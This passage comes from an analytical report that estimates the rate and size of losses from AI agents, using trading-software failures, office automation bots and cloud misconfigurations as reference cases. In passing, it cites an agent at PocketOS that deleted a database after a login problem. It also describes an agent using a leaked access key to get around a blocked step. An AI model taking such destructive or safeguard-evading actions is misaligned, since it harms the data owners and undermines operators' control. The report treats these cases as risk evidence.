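The fault originated in 2003, nine years before the loss, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which then had no way to stop sending child orders.

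In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, so the flag still switched on Power Peg on the eighth. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

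Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its technicians tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

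By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Two malfunctions in August 2013

Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, had a similar failure on August 16, 2013. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, the firm's trading program bought more than 7 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) of shares in two minutes, and the main Shanghai index rose 5.96%. China Daily (2013) reported that the system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days and was outside the firm's risk controls.

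In its first statement, Everbright estimated its possible loss at 194 million yuan, or about $31 million (China Daily's *Trading mishap reveals flaws in securities sector* (2013)). This was a paper loss because the firm still held the shares and promised not to sell them. Its penalties came to 523 million yuan, including 87 million yuan of illegal gains (China Daily's *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading* (2013)). The loss figures here exclude all fines because fines reflect the regulator's view of a firm's conduct. Including the penalties would nearly quadruple Everbright's figure.

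On August 20, 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned tentative options orders into live ones and priced them all at $1. The SEC (2015) found that the firm sent about 16,000 of these orders to US exchanges and that about 1.5 million options contracts changed hands within minutes of the market opening. Goldman's systems automatically blocked orders when too many went out at once, but an employee lifted several of the blocks.

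Goldman and Everbright lost similar amounts for different reasons. The exchanges canceled or repriced many of Goldman's trades under their rules on clearly erroneous prices. Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without that relief, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The Shanghai Stock Exchange let all of Everbright's trades stand because each order had met its rules on price and size, and Chinese law did not allow it to change the result. The exchange notes that a wrong price is much easier to recognize than a wrong quantity, since a large order may be intentional.

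### Citigroup's typing error

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows how much of the order got past each control.

| Stage | Value remaining |
|---|---|
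| Order as the trader entered it | $444 billion |
| After two hard blocks, which a trader can't override | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | $189 billion |
| After the system suspended 242 orders during trading | About $26 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million on an order that had triggered 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. The window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The trader discovered the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order. Two monitoring teams had received automatic alerts, but neither warned the trader in time, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the UK's two main financial regulators.

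Whether such a case belongs in the reference class depends on the question being asked. The software carried out the order it received, so it didn't malfunction. But if an AI agent had typed the $58 million into the wrong field, the same loss would be an agent incident. Wrong targets, including wrong amounts, were the most common cause of real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The count below therefore lists typing errors separately.

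The three cases with a known trading volume also show that a loss is roughly the value of the unwanted trades multiplied by the share of that value the firm loses on them.

| Firm | Unwanted trades | Loss | Loss as a share of the trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | $6.65 billion | $460 million | 6.9% |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4 billion | $48 million | 3.4% |
| Everbright, 2013 | $1.1 billion | $31 million, on paper | 2.8% |

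At these loss rates, a firm would need between $14 billion and $36 billion of unwanted trades to lose $1 billion. Citigroup came fairly close, since it would have lost about $890 million if the remaining $26 billion had all sold at a loss of 3.4%. This estimate is only illustrative, because larger sales would have pushed prices down further, and exchanges or Citigroup's own controls might have stopped some of the selling.

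### The flash crash and other market-wide losses

There is no agreed figure for the direct loss from the most famous failure of algorithmic trading, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) describes the crash using the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Prices were already falling that day when a fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about ten minutes. They then reached their holding limits and began selling, often to one another.

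This rapid trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Other programs, which profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. Some shares of the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

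Investigators disagreed about how much the one large sale mattered. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" but that the markets went into shock when the sale began. CME Group (2010), which ran the futures market, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way.

The $1 trillion fall in share values during the 2010 flash crash was temporary and doesn't count as a direct loss. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money, but those who bought from them gained, and the exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60% away from a reference price. The algorithm of the fund whose selling helped set off the crash also followed its instructions, so nothing had clearly malfunctioned. Citigroup's $48 million loss from its 2022 trading error is likewise separate from the fall of just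 over 4% in an index of European shares that coincided with the error.

Kirilenko and Lo also describe heavy losses in August 2007 at hedge funds that chose their trades by computer. The most likely explanation is that one or more funds had to sell quickly, which lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds and forced them to sell too. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The funds had intended to make these investments, so the losses were not operational failures.

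### A dated list of losses

The table combines the cases in Kirilenko and Lo with those in enforcement actions by US, UK and Chinese regulators. It includes only losses above $1 million with a published figure.

| Date | Firm | What happened | Direct loss | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Knight | A trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill | Nearly $7.5 million | Malfunction from wrong data |
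| May 2012 | Nasdaq | Exchange software got stuck in a loop during Facebook's stock market debut | About $100 million to traders, by some estimates | Malfunction at an exchange |
| August 2012 | Knight | Old code sent millions of orders | More than $460 million | Malfunction |
| August 2013 | Everbright | A new program bought shares by mistake | About $31 million, first estimate | Malfunction |
| August 2013 | Goldman Sachs | A configuration error released mispriced orders | $38 million | Malfunction |
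| May 2018 | Citigroup | Staff resent half of a paired trade after an exchange rejected both halves | $2.7 million | Human error and a missing check |
| May 2022 | Citigroup | A trader typed an amount into the wrong field | $48 million | Human error |

Trading firms had four recorded malfunctions with losses above $1 million, including one above $100 million and none above $1 billion. Including Nasdaq would add a fifth above $1 million and possibly a second above $100 million, since the estimate is right at $100 million. Including Citigroup's errors would add two above $1 million.

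The list is certainly incomplete. It leaves out a bug at Citigroup in May 2021 that generated more than a million orders for one stock, because the regulator gives no loss figure. It also leaves out the failed stock market debut of the exchange operator BATS in March 2012, because Kirilenko and Lo give no cost. A software bug sent BATS's own shares from $15.25 to less than a tenth of a cent in a second and a half, and the company canceled the offering.

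### The rate per firm-year

The firms and period used to calculate a rate should be chosen without reference to the losses. This estimate covers firms trading in the United States from July 14, 2011, when the main US rule on automated orders took effect, to December 5, 2026. There were three recorded malfunctions in those 15.4 years, two at Knight and one at Goldman. The estimate excludes Nasdaq because an exchange is a different kind of business.

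Kirilenko and Lo report that the number of high-frequency traders is "quite small" but give no figure, so the number of firms used here is an assumption. If 100 firms traded by algorithm on a large scale throughout the period, the exposure was 1,540 firm-years.

| Direct loss above | Recorded malfunctions | Rate per firm-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 | 0.19% | 0.04% to 0.57% |
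| $100 million | 1 | 0.065% | 0.002% to 0.36% |
| $1 billion | 0 | No estimate | Up to 0.19% |

The intervals come from the Poisson model. For one recorded loss, the upper limit is 5.57 expected losses, at which the chance of seeing one or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.025 expected losses, at which the chance of seeing one or more is 2.5%. The last row uses the rule of three.

The intervals reflect chance variation but not uncertainty about the number of firms, which is assumed to be 100. Every rate would be a fifth as high with 500 firms and twice as high with 50. Treating the whole US market as one unit removes the need to assume a number of firms. One loss above $100 million in 15.4 years implies a 6% chance of at least one such loss in a given year, with an interval from 0.2% to 30%.

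The rate for losses above $1 million is probably far too low. Knight's $7.5 million loss appears in the SEC's order only because the SEC was investigating a much larger loss that occurred ten months later. Citigroup's $2.7 million loss likewise appears in a notice about its 2022 error. These investigations allow a second estimate. The SEC examined Knight's controls over about 1.1 years and the Prudential Regulation Authority examined Citigroup's over about 4.2 years, or 5.2 firm-years in total. Besides the two losses that prompted the investigations, two exceeded $1 million in those periods, a rate of 0.38 per firm-year.

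That is about 200 times the rate in the table. It overstates the risk at a typical firm, because regulators investigated these two firms for weak controls, and one of the two losses was partly human error. But even if typical firms had such losses only a tenth as often, the public record would contain about one in 20 of them. This is consistent with the wide reporting factor assumed earlier for agent losses above $1 million, and the evidence comes from an industry with much stricter supervision.

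### Whether controls reduced the losses

The US market access rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders if they look erroneous or would exceed the firm's financial limits. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After the $7.5 million loss, it fixed the system responsible but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC first enforced the rule in October 2013, when Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

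Exchanges also introduced trading halts after the flash crash. The first version stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% or more within five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*). Later rules halt the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Halts limit extreme prices, but they don't necessarily stop a firm from building up a large unwanted position at fairly normal prices. Knight traded in 154 stocks, and only 37 of them moved by more than 10% while its orders made up most of the trading.

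A kill switch, which immediately stops a program's orders, addresses that problem more directly. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. Goldman's automatic blocks worked much like a kill switch until the employee lifted them. The SEC found that staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the firm's policies on them.

All three US malfunctions in the estimate happened before 2014. If losses were equally likely at any time, all three would fall before 2014 less than 1% of the time, or about 3% of the time if Knight's two losses count as one because they share the same weak controls. This is some evidence of improvement, but it is weaker than these percentages suggest because 2014 was chosen as the dividing line after the dates were known. Regulators also took about two years to publish the Goldman and Citigroup cases, so losses from 2025 and 2026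 may still be unknown. There is almost no evidence of improvement for losses above $100 million, since a single loss would fall before 2014 about 16% of the time by chance.

The Citigroup case is better evidence that controls work, because it shows what each control stopped. Automatic blocks and suspensions held back about 94% of the order, while warnings that relied on the trader's attention stopped none of it. Citigroup also applied its controls unevenly. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, and the same limit in London would have stopped the entire order. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls in the four years before the error.

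### How far trading resembles the use of agents

Speed is the clearest similarity between trading algorithms and autonomous software agents. Kirilenko and Lo argue that fast trading weakens any safeguard that depends on human judgment, because losses build up before a person can react. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to respond and still made the problem worse, so having a person who can interrupt an agent may offer less protection than it seems.

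Excess authority also contributed to the incidents in both settings. SMARS could spend billions of dollars through an account with a $2 million limit, and the agent at PocketOS had a similarly unrestricted access key. Citigroup's 711 warnings resemble the approval prompts that people click through when they supervise coding agents.

Failures could also spread among agents, though probably in a different way than among the hedge funds in 2007, which affected one another through market prices. Companies whose agents delete files or change servers are not linked through prices, but a faulty update to a shared model could affect them all at once, and agents that trade would be exposed to both risks.

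The loss rate for trading software is hard to apply directly to autonomous agents. An order router does one narrow job, so a firm can cap its losses in dollars. A firm can't set such a cap on a command that deletes a database, because the loss depends on what the database holds and whether a backup exists. Trading firms also face rules specific to automated orders, with fines for weak controls, while a wholesaler that lets an agent manage its servers usually has no comparable supervision. Given comparable authority, agents may therefore cause losses above $1 million more often per firm-year than trading software does.

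Severity probably differs in the opposite direction, with agent errors usually causing smaller losses than trading errors. Knight lost $460 million because it could commit billions of dollars within minutes, and few companies give an agent that much financial authority. Most agent losses come from repairs and interrupted work, which build up over hours or days and leave more time to limit the damage. The trading rate is therefore most useful as a starting point for estimating losses above $100 million where agents can trade or make large payments, such as in much larger versions of the AI-run cryptocurrency wallets described earlier.

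## Failures of robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates office programs much as a clerk would. Each automation, called a bot, either replays what a person did on screen or follows a simple script, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks to Avoid*. Banks, insurers and government agencies use bots to copy data between systems, fill in forms, send emails and generate bills. Bots work in many of the same programs as today's office agents, often with nobody watching, but they can't choose steps that aren't in their scripts.

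### How a bot goes wrong

Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier examples has a bot that pays 400 supplier invoices each working day, averaging $600 including tax. The bot copies the supplier's number and the amount from the purchasing system into the accounting program, then clicks to approve the payment. The table shows three ways the bot could fail, with invented figures.

| Fault | What the bot does | What staff notice | Overpayment |
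|---|---|---|---|
| An update renames the approval button | Stops | Unpaid invoices piling up | None |
| An update changes the amount field to include the 20% tax | Adds the tax a second time to every invoice | Nothing unusual | $48,000 a day |
| The bot crashes after 250 invoices and a clerk restarts the whole batch | Pays the 250 again | A batch that finished late | $150,000 |

Ordinary faults can disrupt robotic process automation (RPA) bots. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) lists new screens, timed-out applications and inaccurate data among the causes of disruption. The consulting firm Protiviti warns about data fields being renamed or reorganized in another system. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA implementations* describes a real case at an investment bank, where a bot was supposed to email trade confirmations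 to customers at the end of each day, but the customers' address fields were empty.

The second fault is the most dangerous of the three because the bot keeps working, repeating the same error on every invoice until somebody checks the amounts. One automation can process batches of "tens of thousands of transactions", according to a guide for US government agencies quoted in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal property and purchasing, wrote the report and added that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. The agency replied that its controls make this technically impossible.

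The loss from a repeated error depends mainly on how long it lasts:

loss = records per day × error per record × days until someone notices − money recovered

At $48,000 a day, the wholesaler's overpayments would pass $1 million in 21 working days. If suppliers returned 90% of the money, the net loss would take about ten months to reach $1 million. Even if they returned nothing, it would take more than 80 years to reach $1 billion. A bot that makes small payments therefore can't lose money nearly as fast as Knight Capital's trading software did.

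### The claim that 30% to 50% of projects fail

The best-known failure figure for RPA comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure by the consulting firm EY, which says that in the firm's experience "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The brochure gives no sample size, method or definition of failure. The same paragraph says that companies often call EY in after a first attempt has failed, so its consultants probably see a higher failure rate than is typical. By November 2019, EY was attributing the figure to "an EY study".

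The brochure's list of ten common problems shows what EY meant by failure. Companies choose processes that are too complex, forget to prepare the computers that the bots will run on, or never reassign the staff whose time the bots save. In EY's worked example, a project that should take two to four weeks takes 10 to 15 because of three such mistakes, and managers may then withdraw their support. The list does not include a running bot paying, deleting or sending the wrong thing.

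An abandoned project can waste money, but it is not a costly incident as defined here, because the software's actions did not cause the loss. If 400 of 1,000 companies abandoned their first project before launch, the failure rate would be 40%, but those 400 projects could not have caused any operational incidents because they never went live.

The sums are also fairly small. The IRS, the US tax agency, paid a contractor $376,450 to help build its first bot, which gathers the information staff need to decide whether a company is eligible for a government contract. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the agency's inspector general, estimated that the bot saved about $328,800 in its first year and could have saved another $485,400 if staff had used it for more contracts. A project like this could count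 as a disappointment even if the bot made no errors.

### How often working bots fail

There is much less research on bots in operation. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation* notes that only a few studies examine the difficulties of introducing RPA, and one of those it cites surveyed just 42 people.

The most detailed figures come from *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023), which analyzed the records of 12 real bots, 10 of them in banking. Two reliable bots served as a benchmark, and the other ten had just gone live and were causing problems. The ten new bots handled between 90 and 1,650 cases each. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 99%, with a median of 92%. Together they failed on about 480 of 4,070 cases, or 12%.

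Průcha chose these bots for their problems, so the 12% is not a typical failure rate. It also doesn't measure harm, because a case that a bot can't process usually goes to a person, while an invoice that it pays in the wrong amount may count as a success. Průcha also found that the bots with the most erratic processing times tended to have the lowest success rates (a correlation of −0.91). Monitoring those times could help a company find bots that keep stalling, but would probably miss the wholesaler's double-tax error, which the bot would make at its normal speed.

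Surveys by software vendors suggest that breakage is common. In a Pega survey that AIwire (2019) reported, 87% of respondents had experienced bot failures. The amount was small for 44%, moderate for 37% and quite large for 6%. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* covers a 2022 survey for another vendor, Robocorp, in which 69% of respondents had a broken bot at least once a week and 41% said repairs took more than five hours.

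Both companies had products to sell to dissatisfied users, and neither result is a rate per bot. A company with 200 bots would have about one breakage a week even if each bot broke only once every four years. Most of these breakages are probably like the one caused by the wholesaler's renamed button, where the bot stops and the main consequences are delay and repair work.

In 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a system that reads documents such as death certificates and generates decisions on claims for death benefits. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the department's inspector general sampled 150 automated claims from January 2023 to March 2024 and estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 claims (83%) contained an error.

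The system makes decisions as well as copying data, so it may not strictly be RPA, but it shows how far errors can spread through automated clerical work. The number of errors is a poor guide to the cost, since an error in a letter may not change a payment. Losses on the 10,300 claims would have to average about $97 per claim to reach $1 million, and about $9,700 to reach $100 million.

### Why verified large losses are scarce

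Audits of RPA programs have found weak controls and exaggerated savings, but little evidence of money lost through bots' errors. GSA OIG reported no actual loss from the agency's 119 active bots. Neither GSA OIG nor TIGTA reported any questioned costs, the auditors' term for spending they consider improper or unsupported. These audits examined security, savings and management, and were not designed to find wrong payments. Court judgments and regulators' enforcement actions may reveal losses that such audits miss.

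Losses may be scarce because the errors cost little. Organizations tend to give bots routine work, and EY advises them to automate the less risky processes first. Many clerical errors can also be reversed. For example, a supplier can return a duplicate payment. In Deloitte's survey *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017), 90% of adopters reported better quality or accuracy. This is some evidence that bots make fewer mistakes than the clerks they replace, although the respondents were judging their own projects and Deloitte is a consulting firm that promotes automation.

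Losses may also go unnoticed or unreported. GSA's rules required staff to review each bot's activity logs every week, but those staff never received access to the logs. The agency also did not carry out the required annual reviews, and in February 2023 it dropped both requirements. At the IRS, the auditors did not test whether the bot's results were accurate. The American Accounting Association's *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, a summary of an interview study, adds that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the work themselves, which would make wrong results harder to recognize.

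Attributing a loss to a bot can be as hard as attributing one to an agent, since some bots log in with an employee's credentials, as GSA's security instructions allowed. Some agencies don't know how many bots they have. According to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023), the US Department of Housing and Urban Development reported 14 bots that saved 13,644 hours of work a year, but its inspector general found seven, which saved 1,015 hours. The inspector general recommended central logs so that auditors could trace what the bots had done (HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023)).

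Poor disclosure could easily explain the lack of public cases at $1 million. Larger losses are harder to hide, as with agents, so low severity is the better explanation above $100 million, though a bot's part in such a loss could still have gone unrecognized.

### Processing errors in bank loss data

Banks keep much better records of operational losses than most organizations. The international capital rules have a loss category called "execution, delivery and process management", which includes data-entry mistakes, missed deadlines and other failures in handling transactions. Double payments would normally belong in this category whether an invoice bot or a clerk made them.

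ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, has the largest relevant collection. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of about €522,000 per event. This average is a poor guide to the cost of a processing error because the database also covers fraud and misconduct. Risk.net's *At EU banks, bad business practices led op risk losses* reports that improper business practices accounted for an average of 45% of losses at 14 large European banks in 2018.

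Banks' total operational losses fell to €13.8 billion in 2024, 42% below the average for the previous five years, which is compatible with automation reducing routine errors. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* attributes the fall largely to fewer conduct and transaction problems and suggests a possible link with digitalization. ORX warns that the nature of operational losses and the rules for reporting them may explain part of the drop in the number of loss events.

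In 2025 total losses reached a five-year low, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. Automation could have caused this by replacing many small human errors with fewer, more expensive system failures, but so could a handful of unusually bad outages. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Incident reports sometimes distinguish causes more clearly. Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* reports that half of the incidents recorded in the financial sector in 2025 began with a system failure or malfunction, a larger share than began with process failures. But system malfunctions include all kinds of software and hardware failures, so this figure doesn't give a rate for bots either.

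Risk.net's *Execution & process errors* reports that heads of operational risk at banks consider everyday mistakes impossible to eliminate and hope to catch them before they become billion-dollar losses. Their concern is a reason for banks to include such a loss in their scenarios, but it doesn't show how often one occurs.

### Using the RPA record for agents

The record of RPA is most useful for estimating small losses. It suggests that companies using agents for clerical work should expect frequent failures, most of them costing far less than $1 million. It also suggests that the cost of a repeated error will depend heavily on how soon somebody checks the results. Comparing payments with invoices daily would limit the wholesaler's double-tax error to $48,000, whether a bot or an agent made it.

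Breakage rates for bots are harder to apply to agents. A bot often stops when its script no longer matches the screen, whereas an agent can look for another way to finish the task. It may find a renamed button and pay the invoices correctly, or it may do something worse than stopping, as the agent at PocketOS did when it responded to a login problem by deleting a database. Agents could therefore break down less often than bots and still cause more harm per failure.

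An agent interprets each invoice anew, so its errors may also vary more than a bot's, which could make them cancel out or attract attention sooner. But if its instructions are ambiguous about tax, the agent could misread thousands of invoices in the same way.

RPA provides neither a count of incidents with losses above $100 million nor a reliable measure of exposure. GSA's 119 bots may have completed many tasks without a known loss, but because GSA did not review their logs weekly, few of those tasks can count as loss-free trials under the rule of three.

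## Cloud misconfiguration breaches and automated outages

Companies that rent computing power and storage from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google, choose most of the settings that control who can read, change or delete their data. A cloud misconfiguration is a mistake in those settings. Such mistakes are a useful reference class because an agent usually works through an existing account and inherits any excess permissions that account has. Researchers have also collected data on far more incidents and losses for cloud systems than for office bots.

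### How a wrong setting becomes a loss

The table applies the four main kinds of misconfiguration to the wholesaler from the earlier examples.

| Fault | Example | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The account for writing sales reports can also delete databases | Delete the live order database while tidying up |
| Public storage | Anyone with the web address can open a folder of invoices | Save customers' bank details in that folder |
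| Exposed credentials | A programmer left an access key in a shared file | Use the key to get around a blocked step |
| Unsafe defaults | Deletions take effect at once unless someone turns on a delay | Make a mistake that nobody has time to reverse |

A misconfiguration can exist for years without causing harm. In a typical breach, an outsider has to find and exploit it. An agent is already inside the company's systems and may come across it during ordinary work, as happened with the access key at PocketOS. Breach rates therefore can't be applied directly to agents, but the number of companies with such faults affects how often both kinds of incident happen.

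Cloud misconfigurations are common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 37% of organizations in one dataset had a cloud administrator account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In another dataset, covering suppliers' cloud systems, fixing half of the weak passwords and excess permissions took almost eight months. Verizon recommends paying special attention to accounts that belong to programs instead of people, since agents will probably use them.

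These figures roughly indicate how often companies have hazards that an agent could encounter, but not how many tasks lead an agent to one. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Without the same figure for organizations that had no such breach, this does not show how much the controls help.

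### The share of breaches caused by errors

Verizon analyzed more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, affecting organizations in 145 countries. Of these, 22,624 were breaches, which Verizon defines as confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorized party. Staff errors accounted for 1,750 of the breaches, or about 8%. Misconfiguration was one of the three most common errors, along with sending data to the wrong person and losing it, so it accounted for less than 8% of breaches.

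That share leaves out many breaches in which a wrong setting played a part. In Verizon's error category, a misconfiguration means that someone put a data store on the internet without proper access controls. If an attacker breaks in and then exploits excess permissions, the breach normally belongs in a different category. The share also excludes outages that disclose no data, because they aren't breaches.

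Verizon's breach report attributed 25% of breaches to errors in its 2024 edition and 12% in its 2025 edition. This drop is weak evidence that people are making fewer mistakes. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of ransomware and extortion cases for the 2026 edition, which would lower the share of errors even if their number stayed the same. According to the report, errors caused breaches slightly more often than a year earlier.

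A share of breaches is also not a company's chance of having one. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against this mistake, using ransomware as his example. It was present in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't give an organization a 48% chance of an attack. The chance for a company also depends on how often companies have breaches of any kind:

annual chance of a breach from an error ≈ annual chance of any breach × share of breaches from errors

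Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) provides a rough figure for the first factor, estimating that a typical organization had a 9.3% chance of at least one security incident in a year. Multiplying this by 8% gives 0.7%, or about one company in 135. This is only an illustration, because Cyentia also counts incidents that disclose no data.

The 9.3% is also probably too high for most companies. Cyentia doesn't know how many organizations exist worldwide, so it divides by the number in its incident database, which excludes every organization with no recorded incident. Companies with more than $100 billion in annual revenue were almost six times as likely to have an incident as those with less than $10 million.

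### What breaches cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% from the previous year. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The sample was not random, so the study can't be used to estimate how often breaches occur. The average also includes lost business, part of which is not direct loss.

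Cyentia studied a database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from company filings, lawsuits and other public records. For incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a known loss, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and the most expensive 5% cost more than $32 million each. A few very expensive incidents can raise the mean far above the typical loss. For example, if 99 breaches cost $600,000 each and one cost $1.34 billion, the mean would be about $14 million.

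IBM's mean is lower than Cyentia's partly because IBM's study excludes the largest breaches. It covers only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. IBM's mean is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of a medium-sized breach, but an insurer can learn almost nothing from it about losses above $100 million.

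The spread also depends on the size of the company, as Cyentia's figures show.

| Company's annual revenue | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

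The typical loss is about six times as high at the largest companies as at the smallest, but the extreme loss is about 29 times as high. At companies with revenue above $10 billion, more than 5% of known losses exceeded $100 million.

Accidents tend to cost less than attacks. Cyentia's closest category to these accidents combines accidental data disclosure with insider misuse. Its median loss fell from $150,200 in 2008 to $6,900 in 2024, possibly because new laws brought many minor cases into the record. Still, a tenth of the known losses in 2024 exceeded $1.6 million. The category doesn't cover deleted databases or outages, so it applies only to agents that expose data.

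Most incidents in the database have no recorded loss, and Cyentia believes that the record is more complete for major ones. If so, the typical incident costs less than the median recorded loss. Relying on press coverage inflates the estimate much more. Cyentia compared its 2024 incidents with a set that the company Feedly had gathered from current news and online reports. The median loss was $950,000 in Cyentia's data and $28.5 million, or 30 times as much, in Feedly's. Anyone who estimated the cost of agent incidents from news stories could overestimate it by a similar factor.

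Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019. They totaled $18 billion, with a median of $47 million. Five exceeded $1 billion each and together made up at least 28% of the total. Few of the losses involved insider misuse, while state-affiliated attackers caused one in five.

### Capital One

In March 2019 an attacker copied personal data about roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada who had applied for or held credit cards from the US bank Capital One. The bank stored the data with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Accounts by the bank and US prosecutors give this sequence:

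1. Capital One ran a firewall, a program that filters web traffic, on a rented server. Because of a misconfiguration, outsiders could make the firewall pass their requests to internal addresses.
2. Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, sent a request through it to an internal service that issues temporary credentials to programs on the server.
3. The credentials were for an account that could list and read the bank's stored files, which was more access than a firewall needed.
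4. Thompson used them to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data out.

Capital One learned of the theft about four months later, when an outsider emailed it a tip. A US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $80 million in 2020. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle claims on behalf of about 98 million people in the United States. The fine doesn't count toward direct loss in this report, but the settlement alone passes the $100 million threshold.

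Thompson needed both faults to get the data. An agent running on the same server with the same account could have read the files without the first fault, because it would already be behind the firewall. A company that gives agents accounts with broad access therefore removes one of the barriers that usually keep misconfigurations from causing harm. But an agent that read the files by accident would probably have cost the bank very little unless it also sent them to someone outside. Thompson was looking for data to take, so the case is better evidence of how severe an incident could be than of how often accidents happen.

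### UniSuper

Three failures in 2024 and 2025 involved no attacker. In the first, Google Cloud automatically deleted a private cloud (a set of computing systems reserved for one customer) used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members.

Google Cloud reported in May 2024 that the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud stemmed from its original setup a year earlier. Google staff had left one field blank in an internal tool, which then set the private cloud to be deleted after a fixed term. UniSuper received no warning because the system sent notices only when a customer had asked for a deletion.

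UniSuper restored its systems from backups that the deletion had not affected, including some in Google's storage. Members could not use their online accounts for about a week. The repair work alone could plausibly have cost more than $1 million, but neither company has published a figure.

The deletion resembles an agent incident in its effects but not its cause. The software followed a fixed rule, and the mistake was a setting that a person had left blank. A year passed between the mistake and the damage, so a trial period of a few months would not have revealed the problem. Agents that schedule deletions or payments far in advance could cause similarly delayed damage.

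### CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer.

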